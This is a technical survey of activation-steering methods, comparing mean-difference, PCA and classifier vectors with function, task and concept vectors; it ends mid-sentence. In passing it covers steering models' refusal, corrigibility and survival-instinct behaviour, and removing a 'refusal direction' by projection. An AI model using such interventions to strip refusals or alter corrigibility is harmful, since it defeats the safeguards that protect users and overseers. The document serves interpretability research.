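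$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-.$$

As Braun points out, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. Shuffling the pairs would therefore give the same vector. Pairing helps only because it makes the two sets of prompts match in everything except the answer. Activation addition is the case of a single pair ($N = 1$), except that it adds the vector at different positions. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the user's prompt.

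They tested seven behaviours on chat versions of Llama 2. One was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

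### Classifier weights

Inference-time intervention appeared two months before Turner's paper, and Turner and colleagues describe it as an independent development of a similar method. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to make models more truthful. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and recorded what each attention head produced at the last token. For each head they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict whether the answer was true:

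$$P(\text{true} \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x).$$

Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues kept the most accurate heads and, at every step of generation, shifted each one's output $x$ along its truthful direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

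Li and colleagues used probes to choose the heads, but for the direction they tested both the probe's weights and the vector from the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones. Later accounts of the method disagree about which of these it uses. Panickssery and colleagues write that it extracts vectors the same way their own method does, and *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) also describes a difference of averages. But Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, define inference-time intervention by its classifier weights. Results for "inference-time intervention" in different papers may therefore come from different vectors.

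The two directions are related. Im and Li show that if the classifier's weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_1 = \frac{\eta}{4}\left(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\right),$$

which points exactly along the mean difference. Later steps can move away from it. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe the relationship for a classical linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant, whose weights are proportional to $S^{-1}(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-)$. The matrix $S$ measures how widely the activations vary within each class. If they vary equally in all directions, the discriminant and the mean difference agree. Otherwise the discriminant gives less weight to directions with a lot of variation. For instance, if the means differ by $(1,1)$ and the variance is 4 along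 the first axis and 1 along the second, it points along $(0.25, 1)$. That is sensible for telling two classes apart, but it is not the shift that carries one class onto the other.

### Principal components: two algorithms with one name

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) mostly used the first principal component of the differences, as Liu and colleagues did soon afterwards for in-context vectors. Zou's group called the extraction procedure "linear artificial tomography" and used "representation engineering" for a whole research programme, but other researchers now often call the procedure "representation engineering".

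Principal component analysis (PCA) can measure variation in two ways. Centred PCA subtracts the mean first and measures variation around it, whereas uncentred PCA measures spread from zero. Standard software usually centres the data automatically. Suppose three pairs of prompts give the differences $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(2,0)$, where the first coordinate represents the behaviour and the second an irrelevant feature of the prompts. Their mean is $(2,0)$, as one would want. Uncentred PCA takes the leading eigenvector of

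$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac{2}{3} \end{pmatrix},$$

which is $(1,0)$, the direction of the mean. Centred PCA subtracts the mean, leaving $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,0)$, and uses

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(d_i-\bar d)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac{2}{3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its leading eigenvector is $(0,1)$, the irrelevant feature.

The two matrices always differ by $\bar d\,\bar d^\top$, so centring removes exactly the part that the differences share. The same problem arises in robotics. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) uses uncentred PCA because centring would remove the consistent motion that the robot is supposed to learn.

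Zou and colleagues largely avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference before running PCA or, for some concepts, by subtracting activations in random pairs. Reversing the signs brings the mean close to zero, so centring removes little, and it doesn't change the differences' spread from zero. In the example, reversing the first and third differences and then centring gives $(0.99, -0.13)$, about 7 degrees from the right direction. PCA cannot distinguish $v$ from $-v$, so they use labelled examples to choose the sign.

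Later descriptions leave out the sign reversal. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the method as PCA on the difference vectors. Im and Li do the same, and add that the first principal component would be undefined if all the differences were identical. That is true only of centred PCA; uncentred PCA would return the shared direction. "Representation engineering" therefore refers to different algorithms in Zou's paper and Im and Li's. On the three differences above, Zou's algorithm finds a direction close to the behaviour, while Im and Li's misses it completely.

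Researchers still use the centred version. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a method that centres the differences, combines the leading components and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference. In the example, this method would give $(0,2)$, which has the right length but the wrong direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) also centres the differences, but it keeps the mean and adds the components to it.

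Uncentred PCA can fail too. According to *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper, the mean direction comes first only if it is uncoupled from the other variation and carries more energy than any other direction. If the differences were $(2,3)$, $(2,-3)$ and $(2,0)$, the matrix would have 4 and 6 on its diagonal, and uncentred PCA would return the irrelevant feature. Zou and colleagues saw something similar in a small fraction of their runs, which did much worse than average when the first component captured a superficial feature of the sampled texts.

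### Im and Li's theorem and comparison

Im and Li asked which fixed vector best carries activations on the unwanted texts onto those on the wanted ones. They measured the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^+ - h^- - v \rVert^2,$$

and proved that the mean difference minimises it. The gradient is $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h^+ - h^-]$, which is zero only when $v$ is the mean difference, and because $\mathcal{L}$ is convex this point is the minimum. Writing $d = h^+ - h^-$ shows what any other choice costs:

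$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d - \bar d \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v \rVert^2.$$

No choice of $v$ affects the first term. In the example, steering with the mean $(2,0)$ gives an error of 0.67, and not steering gives 4.67. The centred component $(0,1)$ gives 5.67, and no rescaling of it can bring the error below 4.67.

The theorem is correct, but we learn little about steering from it. It restates a familiar property of averages and would hold for any two sets of texts, even if no behaviour distinguished them. It also concerns distances between activations, whereas steering has to change what the model writes, and only experiments can show whether changing those distances changes the text.

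Im and Li compared the formulas on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used the residual stream at layer 13 for every formula and chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on separate data. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of differences | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
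| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| One-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem) | 65.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 55.8 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 43.1 |

In Im and Li's comparison, the mean difference performed best every time. They label the columns with the names of contrastive activation addition, representation engineering and inference-time intervention, but the results are not a ranking of those methods as first published. Zou's representation engineering method reverses signs before PCA, and Li's inference-time intervention acts on selected attention heads, with the mean difference as one of its options.

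PCA probably scored low because it can pick up the answer's letter instead of the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues, whose set-up Im and Li built on, noticed that activations at the answer always separate by letter, A or B. If the target answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, each difference contains the behaviour plus or minus the contrast between the letters. Averaging the differences cancels the letter contrast, but centred PCA subtracts that average, so it removes the behaviour and can return the letter contrast. This would also explain why Im and Li found that PCA on the raw activations scored within half a point of PCA on the differences for all seven behaviours. They did not test this explanation.

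The classifier's lower scores may partly reflect the length of its vector. Im and Li found that this vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. They tested multipliers only up to 3, and larger ones might have narrowed the gap. In open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated, the classifier did better on three of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the ratings with the vector added and subtracted differed by 7.58 points for the classifier and 2.28 for the mean difference.

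The mean difference also lowered the target answer's probability on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer, by 34 points for refusal and 53 for survival instinct. The classifier raised it by 3 and 7 points. The theorem doesn't rule out this harm, because its objective covers only the move from unwanted to wanted activations, and steering adds the same vector to activations that are already wanted.

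Independent evidence suggests that the difference in means is a good direction for intervention. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) compared directions from several kinds of probe by reflecting activations across the plane perpendicular to each. The difference in means had the most causal influence on the model's output, which agreed with earlier findings by Zou and colleagues and by Marks and Tegmark.

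### Directions named after behaviours

More recent names often refer to the behaviour rather than the method. The refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024, is the mean activation on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones. Pham and colleagues explain that researchers compute a candidate at every layer and token position, then often choose the one with the strongest or clearest effect. Besides adding it, they can remove it from the residual stream with a projection:

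$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length one. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent traits such as evil and sycophancy. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, list them among the uses of the difference in means. Panickssery and colleagues had already computed a sycophancy vector in 2023, so the newer one differs in the texts behind it, not in the basic arithmetic.

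The formula itself has at least five names. Li and colleagues call it "mass mean shift", Panickssery and colleagues "mean difference", Im and Li "mean of differences", Pham and colleagues "difference-in-means", and Hiramatsu and colleagues "DiffMean". *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the formula as the most established way to construct a steering vector. Citations also vary. Im and Li cite Panickssery under another surname, Rimsky, and list Turner's paper under the title *Activation addition*.

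These five names refer to the same calculation, but the resulting vector depends on the prompts and on which tokens are averaged. Panickssery and colleagues average over answer letters, while Hiramatsu and colleagues average over every token of a response. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions, although they steered about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs of prompts lined up more closely with their mean.

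A behavioural name can also make a vector sound more specific than it is. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They treat a steering vector as a mixture of several concepts and train a sparse autoencoder on the individual differences to separate those concepts. They skip the usual centring so that each difference remains a sum of the learned directions.

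Most of these methods apply the same vector to every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that adding a fixed amount ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, which is consistent with the harm that Im and Li measured. Zou and colleagues got better results by running each input with two contrasting prompts and recomputing the difference, but this requires extra computation each time. Pham and colleagues point out that two sets of activations can have the same mean but different spreads, in which case the mean difference is zero even though the sets are easy to tell apart.

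A vector's direction therefore depends on the choice of texts to contrast, whether the calculation keeps the mean, and whether it discounts directions with a lot of variation. The published names poorly reflect these choices. Activation addition and contrastive activation addition use the same formula with different amounts of data, while "representation engineering" covers two formulas that can produce completely different directions.

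The names for the field also overlap. Turner and colleagues call it activation engineering, Zou and colleagues call it representation engineering, and Panickssery and colleagues use both terms for the same set of techniques. The term "steering vector" is also used for vectors that involve no contrast. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), for example, applies it to the plain average that Todd and colleagues computed from prompts of worked examples.

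## Experiments on whether the vectors are the same thing

Researchers have used experiments to compare activation vectors because formulas can't settle whether two vectors are the same thing. They have mainly tested whether the vectors point the same way, whether they come from the same parts of the model, whether one can replace the other, and whether they work on the same tasks and in the same contexts.

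### What each test can show

The direction test is the easiest to run, since it needs only a cosine similarity, but a low similarity is weak evidence that two vectors do different things. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to make a model treat a meaningless codename as a known function, such as division by four. Five training runs for one function, each with a different random seed, produced vectors with low cosine similarities to one another. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, cited in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), found over 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

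Nadaf tested whether a vector's direction predicts how well it transfers between different wordings of a task. He wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks (for antonyms, they included *The opposite of X is* and *antonym(X) =*), extracted a vector with each template, and tried it on the other seven. Across six models, this made 4,032 combinations. After controlling for task, cosine similarity explained at most a further 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Nadaf calls his vectors function vectors, but each is a difference in means between prompts with examples and prompts without them, so his result is about vectors made by a different method from Todd's.

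The component test asks whether two vectors come from the same attention heads. It doesn't apply to Hendel's task vectors, which take the whole residual stream. Any overlap has to be compared with chance. Two random sets of $K$ heads, from a model with $N$ heads, share on average

$$\frac{K^2}{N}$$

heads. For two sets of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads, that is 0.4, so sharing four heads would be ten times chance even though 16 of the 20 differ. Passing the component test is not enough to make two vectors the same, either. Todd's function vectors all use the same heads, whatever the task.

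In a swap test, a researcher replaces one vector with the other and checks whether the model's output changes. A fair swap uses the same layer, strength and prompts for both vectors, and the same method of either adding the vector to the model's activations or replacing them with it. If the output stays the same, the vectors have the same effect on whatever the researcher measured, which may be a small part of what they do. If the output changes, the reason may only be that one vector works better at the chosen layer.

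The range test compares the tasks, prompts and models on which each vector works. Of the four tests, it gives the best practical reason for keeping two names, because a researcher who ignores a difference in range will eventually use a vector where it doesn't work. But range depends on tuning, and researchers rarely tune both vectors equally when comparing them.

### Precise answers and changes of style

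In an early test from 2024, Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors across a range of tasks on Llama 2-Chat 7B. They mention seven tasks but list six. Four have precise answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising words. The other two involve changing style, by making toxic sentences polite and negative reviews positive.

Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four precise tasks but worse on both changes of style. On capitalisation, the model scored 97% with a function vector and 66.5% with the best in-context vector. On reviews, one of the style tasks, the function vector lowered the share of positive outputs from 24% to 15%, though it was meant to raise it.

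Brumley and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores used to choose the heads. For each task, they added up the causal effects of the top 20 heads. The total was high for capital cities and low for detoxification, and function vectors worked better on tasks with higher totals. If no small set of heads controls politeness, a function vector built from the top heads would capture little of it.

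Some of the difference came from where the vectors were inserted. Moving the function vector from its usual place, a third of the way up the model, to a middle layer improved average performance on the style-change tasks by 10.36%. Adding it at two middle layers improved performance by up to 21.36%. On precise tasks, every alternative location made function vectors less accurate. In-context vectors became less effective on all tasks when Brumley and colleagues added them at fewer layers.

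The tuning also favoured in-context vectors. Brumley and colleagues chose the strength and number of example pairs for these vectors separately for each task, but kept function vectors at a fixed strength because their attempts to vary it produced incoherent text. Function vectors still did better on precise tasks, which makes that result more convincing than their poor results on style. Better tuning might improve the style results, although the low head scores suggest a limit.

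### The same task in a different prompt

If a function vector represented a task independently of the prompt, it should be the same whether the prompt conveyed the task by examples or by an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extending Todd's method to instructions such as *Map a country to its capital city*. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text, where Todd had shuffled the answers in the examples, and looked for the attention heads that best restored the right answer. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50%.

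Most of the heads were different, however. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Unstable rankings are unlikely to explain this small overlap, because the top heads changed little when Davidson and colleagues varied the length of the instructions or the type of uninformative text.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using either instructions or examples to choose the heads and the other kind of prompt to compute those heads' average outputs. Both mixtures did worse than vectors that used the same kind of prompt for both steps. In most tests, the drop in performance was smaller when instructions chose the heads and examples supplied the outputs than in the reverse case. They infer that the heads used for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples,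 while the heads used for examples are less useful for instructions.

Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which would make sense if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. The difference in attention heads is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of vector are not the same.

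Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used only examples and varied their format. They tested seven concepts, such as antonym and cause-and-effect, in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language and English multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 across all seven concepts. Judged only by direction, an antonym vector from open-ended questions would therefore look more like a synonym vector from open-ended questions than like an antonym vector from multiple choice.

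The component test gives the opposite result. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found the same function-vector heads as before, but the heads' outputs change with the format. Some of this change is expected, because the correct answer to a multiple-choice prompt is a letter. The correct output after *unveil* is *d*, the label of *conceal*, so a vector that only produced antonyms would give the wrong answer.

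### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not the format. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. They ranked the heads by how closely these similarities followed a pattern of 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

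The table shows how many heads the two rankings have in common when each contributes its top 3 to 100.

| Heads taken from each ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top 50 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Top 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

The zeros in the upper rows show that the two rankings favour different heads, but not that the rankings are unrelated, since two random sets of five would usually share none either. The numbers in the bottom row are above chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 sets share 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten. Both kinds of head occur in similar layers, which could explain some of the excess. The overlap among the top 100 matters little for function vectors,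 because only a few heads have a measurable causal effect.

Function vectors and concept vectors also steer differently. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with prompts that gave three examples of one concept, followed by two of English-to-French translation. Unsteered models tended to translate the next word, and steering was meant to make them apply the first concept instead. For the query *salty*, an antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. The function vector from French prompts instead raised the probabilities of French word beginnings, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of *sweet* by 49, 54 and 35 points.

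That example is a single query, but the overall results were similar. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. On bare prompts, concept vectors did almost nothing. They seem able to strengthen a concept already in the prompt but not to introduce one, so they can't replace function vectors in the experiment that gave them their name.

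### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Naming is also a problem for attention heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that token again. After *Ada Lovelace met Babbage, and Ada*, it would favour *Lovelace*. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that such heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. Later work on function vectors attributed the same ability to function vector heads, so the two names might have referred to the same heads.

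Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction by giving a model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and recording how much attention each head paid to the right earlier token. For function vectors, they used Todd's measure of causal effect. In seven models, none of the top 2% of heads on one score were in the top 2% on the other. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%.

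The zero overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, since the smallest model has only 48 heads and its top 2% is a single head. The full rankings show a clearer relationship. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy fell on tasks specified by examples. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy fell no more than when they disabled random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. When they disabled function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

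The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the function-vector score already measures how much a head helps with tasks of this kind, while the induction score only measures where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this circularity by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring how much ablating them hurt performance on 19 others.

Yin and Steinhardt also traced part of the disagreement to two meanings of "in-context learning." Olsson and colleagues had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected Olsson's measure more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling Olsson's measure "token-loss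 difference" instead.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Separate names for induction heads and function-vector heads are useful for describing a trained model, but the same head can fit each name at different points in training.

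### Task vectors and function vectors

The best evidence that task vectors and function vectors are related is where they form. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*) gave Gemma 3 models examples that alternated *Q:* and *A:*, then took task vectors from different tokens. Only vectors from the colon just before the answer worked reliably. Vectors from the other formatting tokens, such as *Q* and the line break, almost always failed, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from the activations there.

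Function vectors followed the same pattern in Qwen3 models, although Li and colleagues had chosen the heads separately for each token. Both kinds of vector also had similar limits on combined tasks. When the model had to give an antonym and then the company behind a product, a vector from the colon token usually helped only with the antonym. Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods extract "similar kinds" of task representation.

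The shared position is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model has to begin its answer at the final colon and any method that captures an instruction for producing the answer would probably succeed there. The shared difficulty with combined tasks is more informative, since a vector from the colon could in principle have carried both parts.

Li and colleagues also found that task vectors could make Gemma 3 do tasks without examples, but function vectors could not. They suspect that Gemma 3's residual stream grows so large in later layers that function vectors need scaling up. If so, the failure comes from how the function vectors were added, not from what they contain.

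Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found the opposite. A function vector worked where something close to a task vector failed. They started from prompts with shuffled answers and changed the last token's activation at layer 7 of a Qwen model for past tenses and layer 8 of a Llama model for Spanish translation. They either added a function vector or replaced the activation with the one from the same prompt with correct answers. As a reference, they made the same replacement at that layer and every later one. The function vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, while replacing the activation at a single layer produced 1.4% and −1.5%.

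Although the replacement resembles Hendel's procedure, two differences help explain why it failed. Shih and colleagues chose layers that suited function vectors, while Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer for task vectors. Shih's prompts also still contained shuffled examples, which later layers could attend to again, while Hendel's contained none. The result shows that the two kinds of vector are not interchangeable at a given layer, but it does not show that task vectors are ineffective.

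The function vectors were also far larger than the model's own activation changes at that point. Correcting the examples typically changed the activation by a length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, and the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the size of those natural changes, the effect almost disappeared. An effective function vector therefore need not recreate the state that examples normally produce, so two vectors with identical effects on the answer might work by different mechanisms.

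Shih and colleagues saw such a difference in a model they had trained to track a changing state. They could change the stored state by editing a small part of the model's activations, and the model then applied the next move to the new state. A function vector produced the same next answer 64% of the time, against 80% for the direct edit. But the two changes to the activations had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25. Although that is well above chance in 3,584 dimensions, most of the function vector lay outside the part that stored the state.

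### When a successful swap misleads

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) reports a swap test on two vectors that should have different effects. One was meant to make a model reason like a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, and the other like a utilitarian, who judges it by the welfare it produces. Xu and Sun computed each vector by contrasting an instruction to use one framework with a neutral instruction, then asked three open models about moral dilemmas. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework.

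Instructions asking for one framework instead of the other changed a score by 0.74 to 0.98 on average. Exchanging the vectors made almost no difference, with upper bounds of 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the model. At the larger of two strengths, 5 to 31% of the paired responses were identical word for word.

The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part $s$ and a difference $d$:

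$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d.$$

If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, then $d$ accounts for a share $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. Xu and Sun found a share of 5 to 8%, which implies a cosine similarity between 0.84 and 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as a vector from the instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, so both vectors mostly encoded the request to use some framework.

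The vectors may have been interchangeable only because they were too weak to have much effect. The strongest vectors in the main experiment were only a sixth to a half as long as the average change that the instructions produced. In Qwen, most of the identical responses also matched the unsteered response. Xu and Sun therefore tried vectors as long as that average change and twice as long. The frameworks still separated poorly, reaching at most about a sixth of the effect of instructions. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did separate at the doubled length, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

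Swapping the Kantian and utilitarian vectors showed that they were nearly interchangeable, even though Kantianism and utilitarianism are rival theories, so neither vector's name is accurate. Comparing each vector only with an unsteered model would not have revealed this.

A swap can also succeed because the vector is very large. In the Qwen model Shih tested, a function vector for a different task, rescaled to the same length, did at least as well as the correct one. In Llama, it had little or no effect. Judged by this swap, two tasks would appear to share a vector in Qwen but not in Llama.

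Even a vector that passes several tests can make the model perform the wrong task. In a 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, researchers extracted function vectors for moving a month forward by $k$ places, so that a shift of three turns February into May. They repeated this with examples drawn from only a few months. When those months were September to December, the model still learned the shift, and vectors from separate halves of the prompts had cosine similarities above 0.99. Adding the vectors to bare prompts raised accuracy from 8% to 26%.

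Yet 95% of the steered outputs were a month next to the one in the question, whatever the value of $k$. The error was hard to see in average accuracy because a neighbouring month is correct, or nearly so, for shifts of 0, 1 and 11. Vectors from all 12 months usually performed the intended shift. The main difference was that prompts from the full set contained 8.6 different months on average, compared with 3.0 for the four-month sets. The researchers found the mistake only by reading the outputs and counting how often each vector gave the intended month and how often it gave a neighbouring one.

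The same experiment tested both recipes with examples from all 12 months. Todd's recipe for function vectors produced vectors that mostly performed the shift, while Hendel's recipe for task vectors produced none that did so for the middle values of $k$.

### Pair by pair

In the verdicts below, two vectors are synonyms only if either can safely replace the other. They are "overlapping" if they share a source or an effect but can't safely replace each other.

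| Pair | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector and function vector | Overlapping | They form at the same token, but each can fail at a layer or in a model where the other works |
| Function vector and in-context vector | Distinct | One is better at precise answers, the other at changes of style |
| Function vectors from examples and from instructions | Overlapping | Both work, but they share only 4 to 7 of their top 20 heads |
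| Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts | Overlapping | The same heads produce nearly orthogonal vectors |
| Function vector and concept vector | Distinct | They use different heads, and only function vectors work on bare prompts |
| Function-vector head and induction head | Distinct after training | Disabling them harms different abilities |
| Kantian vector and utilitarian vector | Near-synonyms | Exchanging them barely changes the response |

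Some differently named methods for computing steering vectors also give nearly the same result. Xu and Sun computed their vectors as a mean difference, as an uncentred principal component and as the weights of a classifier, and all three pointed in almost the same direction. This agreement depends on the data, and it doesn't extend to centred PCA. In-context vectors also use a principal component, so they may point in nearly the same direction as the mean difference, but they are a different intervention because they are added at every layer and position.

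The conclusion about task and function vectors is the least certain, because the experiments changed both the vector and the method of inserting it. A better experiment would extract both vectors from the same prompts, then test each one by adding it to the residual stream and by replacing the residual stream with it, at every layer and over a range of strengths. If the two vectors gave matching results under the same insertion method, the two names would mostly describe two ways of inserting one representation. If function vectors still failed where task vectors worked, the missing information would have to be in the parts of the residual stream that Todd's extraction method leaves out.

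## Task vectors in weights and in activations

The term "task vector" originally referred to a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a pre-trained model with weights $w_{\text{pre}}$, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one task to get $w_{\text{ft}}$, and subtracted:

$$\tau = w_{\text{ft}} - w_{\text{pre}}.$$

They edited a model by adding a multiple of this vector to its weights:

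$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \lambda\tau.$$

With $w = w_{\text{pre}}$ and $\lambda = 1$, this gives the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction, which should make the model worse at the task. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the rate only to 1.8%.

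Ilharco and colleagues also added task vectors together, using an image model fine-tuned separately on eight classification tasks. Adding two of the vectors to the original model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, which may be why they interfered with each other so little.

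"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tests analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen". To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, it takes a sentiment vector from Amazon reviews, adds a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracts one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. A small language model edited this way reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels alone and 91.1% after fine-tuning on Yelp labels.

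### A deliberate homonym

In a footnote, Hendel and colleagues credit Ilharco's group with coining "task vector" for directions in weight space. They explain that their own vectors are in activation space but "share a similar motivation and thus we overload the term". Readers therefore have to work out which meaning applies. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), the term means a difference between weights, while in Yang and colleagues' *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), it means an activation.

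For GPT-J, a weight-space task vector has about six billion numbers and requires a fine-tuning run, whereas Hendel's activation-space task vector has 4,096 numbers and requires one prompt. A weight-space vector changes how the model processes every input without adding computation per run, while an activation vector affects only the runs and tokens where someone inserts it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as easy to reverse and fine-tuning as hard to reverse, although anyone who has kept $\tau$ can undo the fine-tuning by subtracting it.

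A reader who confused the two would also apply results where they don't hold. Ilharco's toxicity experiment is not evidence that subtracting one of Hendel's vectors would make a model forget a task. Hendel's method replaces an activation, so it doesn't define subtraction. Similarly, the near-right angles between weight-space vectors don't imply anything about the angles between activations.

### From a weight change to a shift in activations

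The two spaces are nevertheless connected, because changing a model's weights changes its activations. Let $h_\ell(x;w)$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ when a model with weights $w$ processes input $x$. For a small weight change $\delta$, the first-order approximation is

$$h_\ell(x;w+\delta) \approx h_\ell(x;w) + D_w h_\ell(x;w)\,\delta,$$

where $D_w h_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights. The last term is the shift that the weight change causes. It contains $x$, so different inputs get different shifts, whereas a steering vector $c$ is the same for all of them. The fixed vector with the smallest average squared error is the mean shift,

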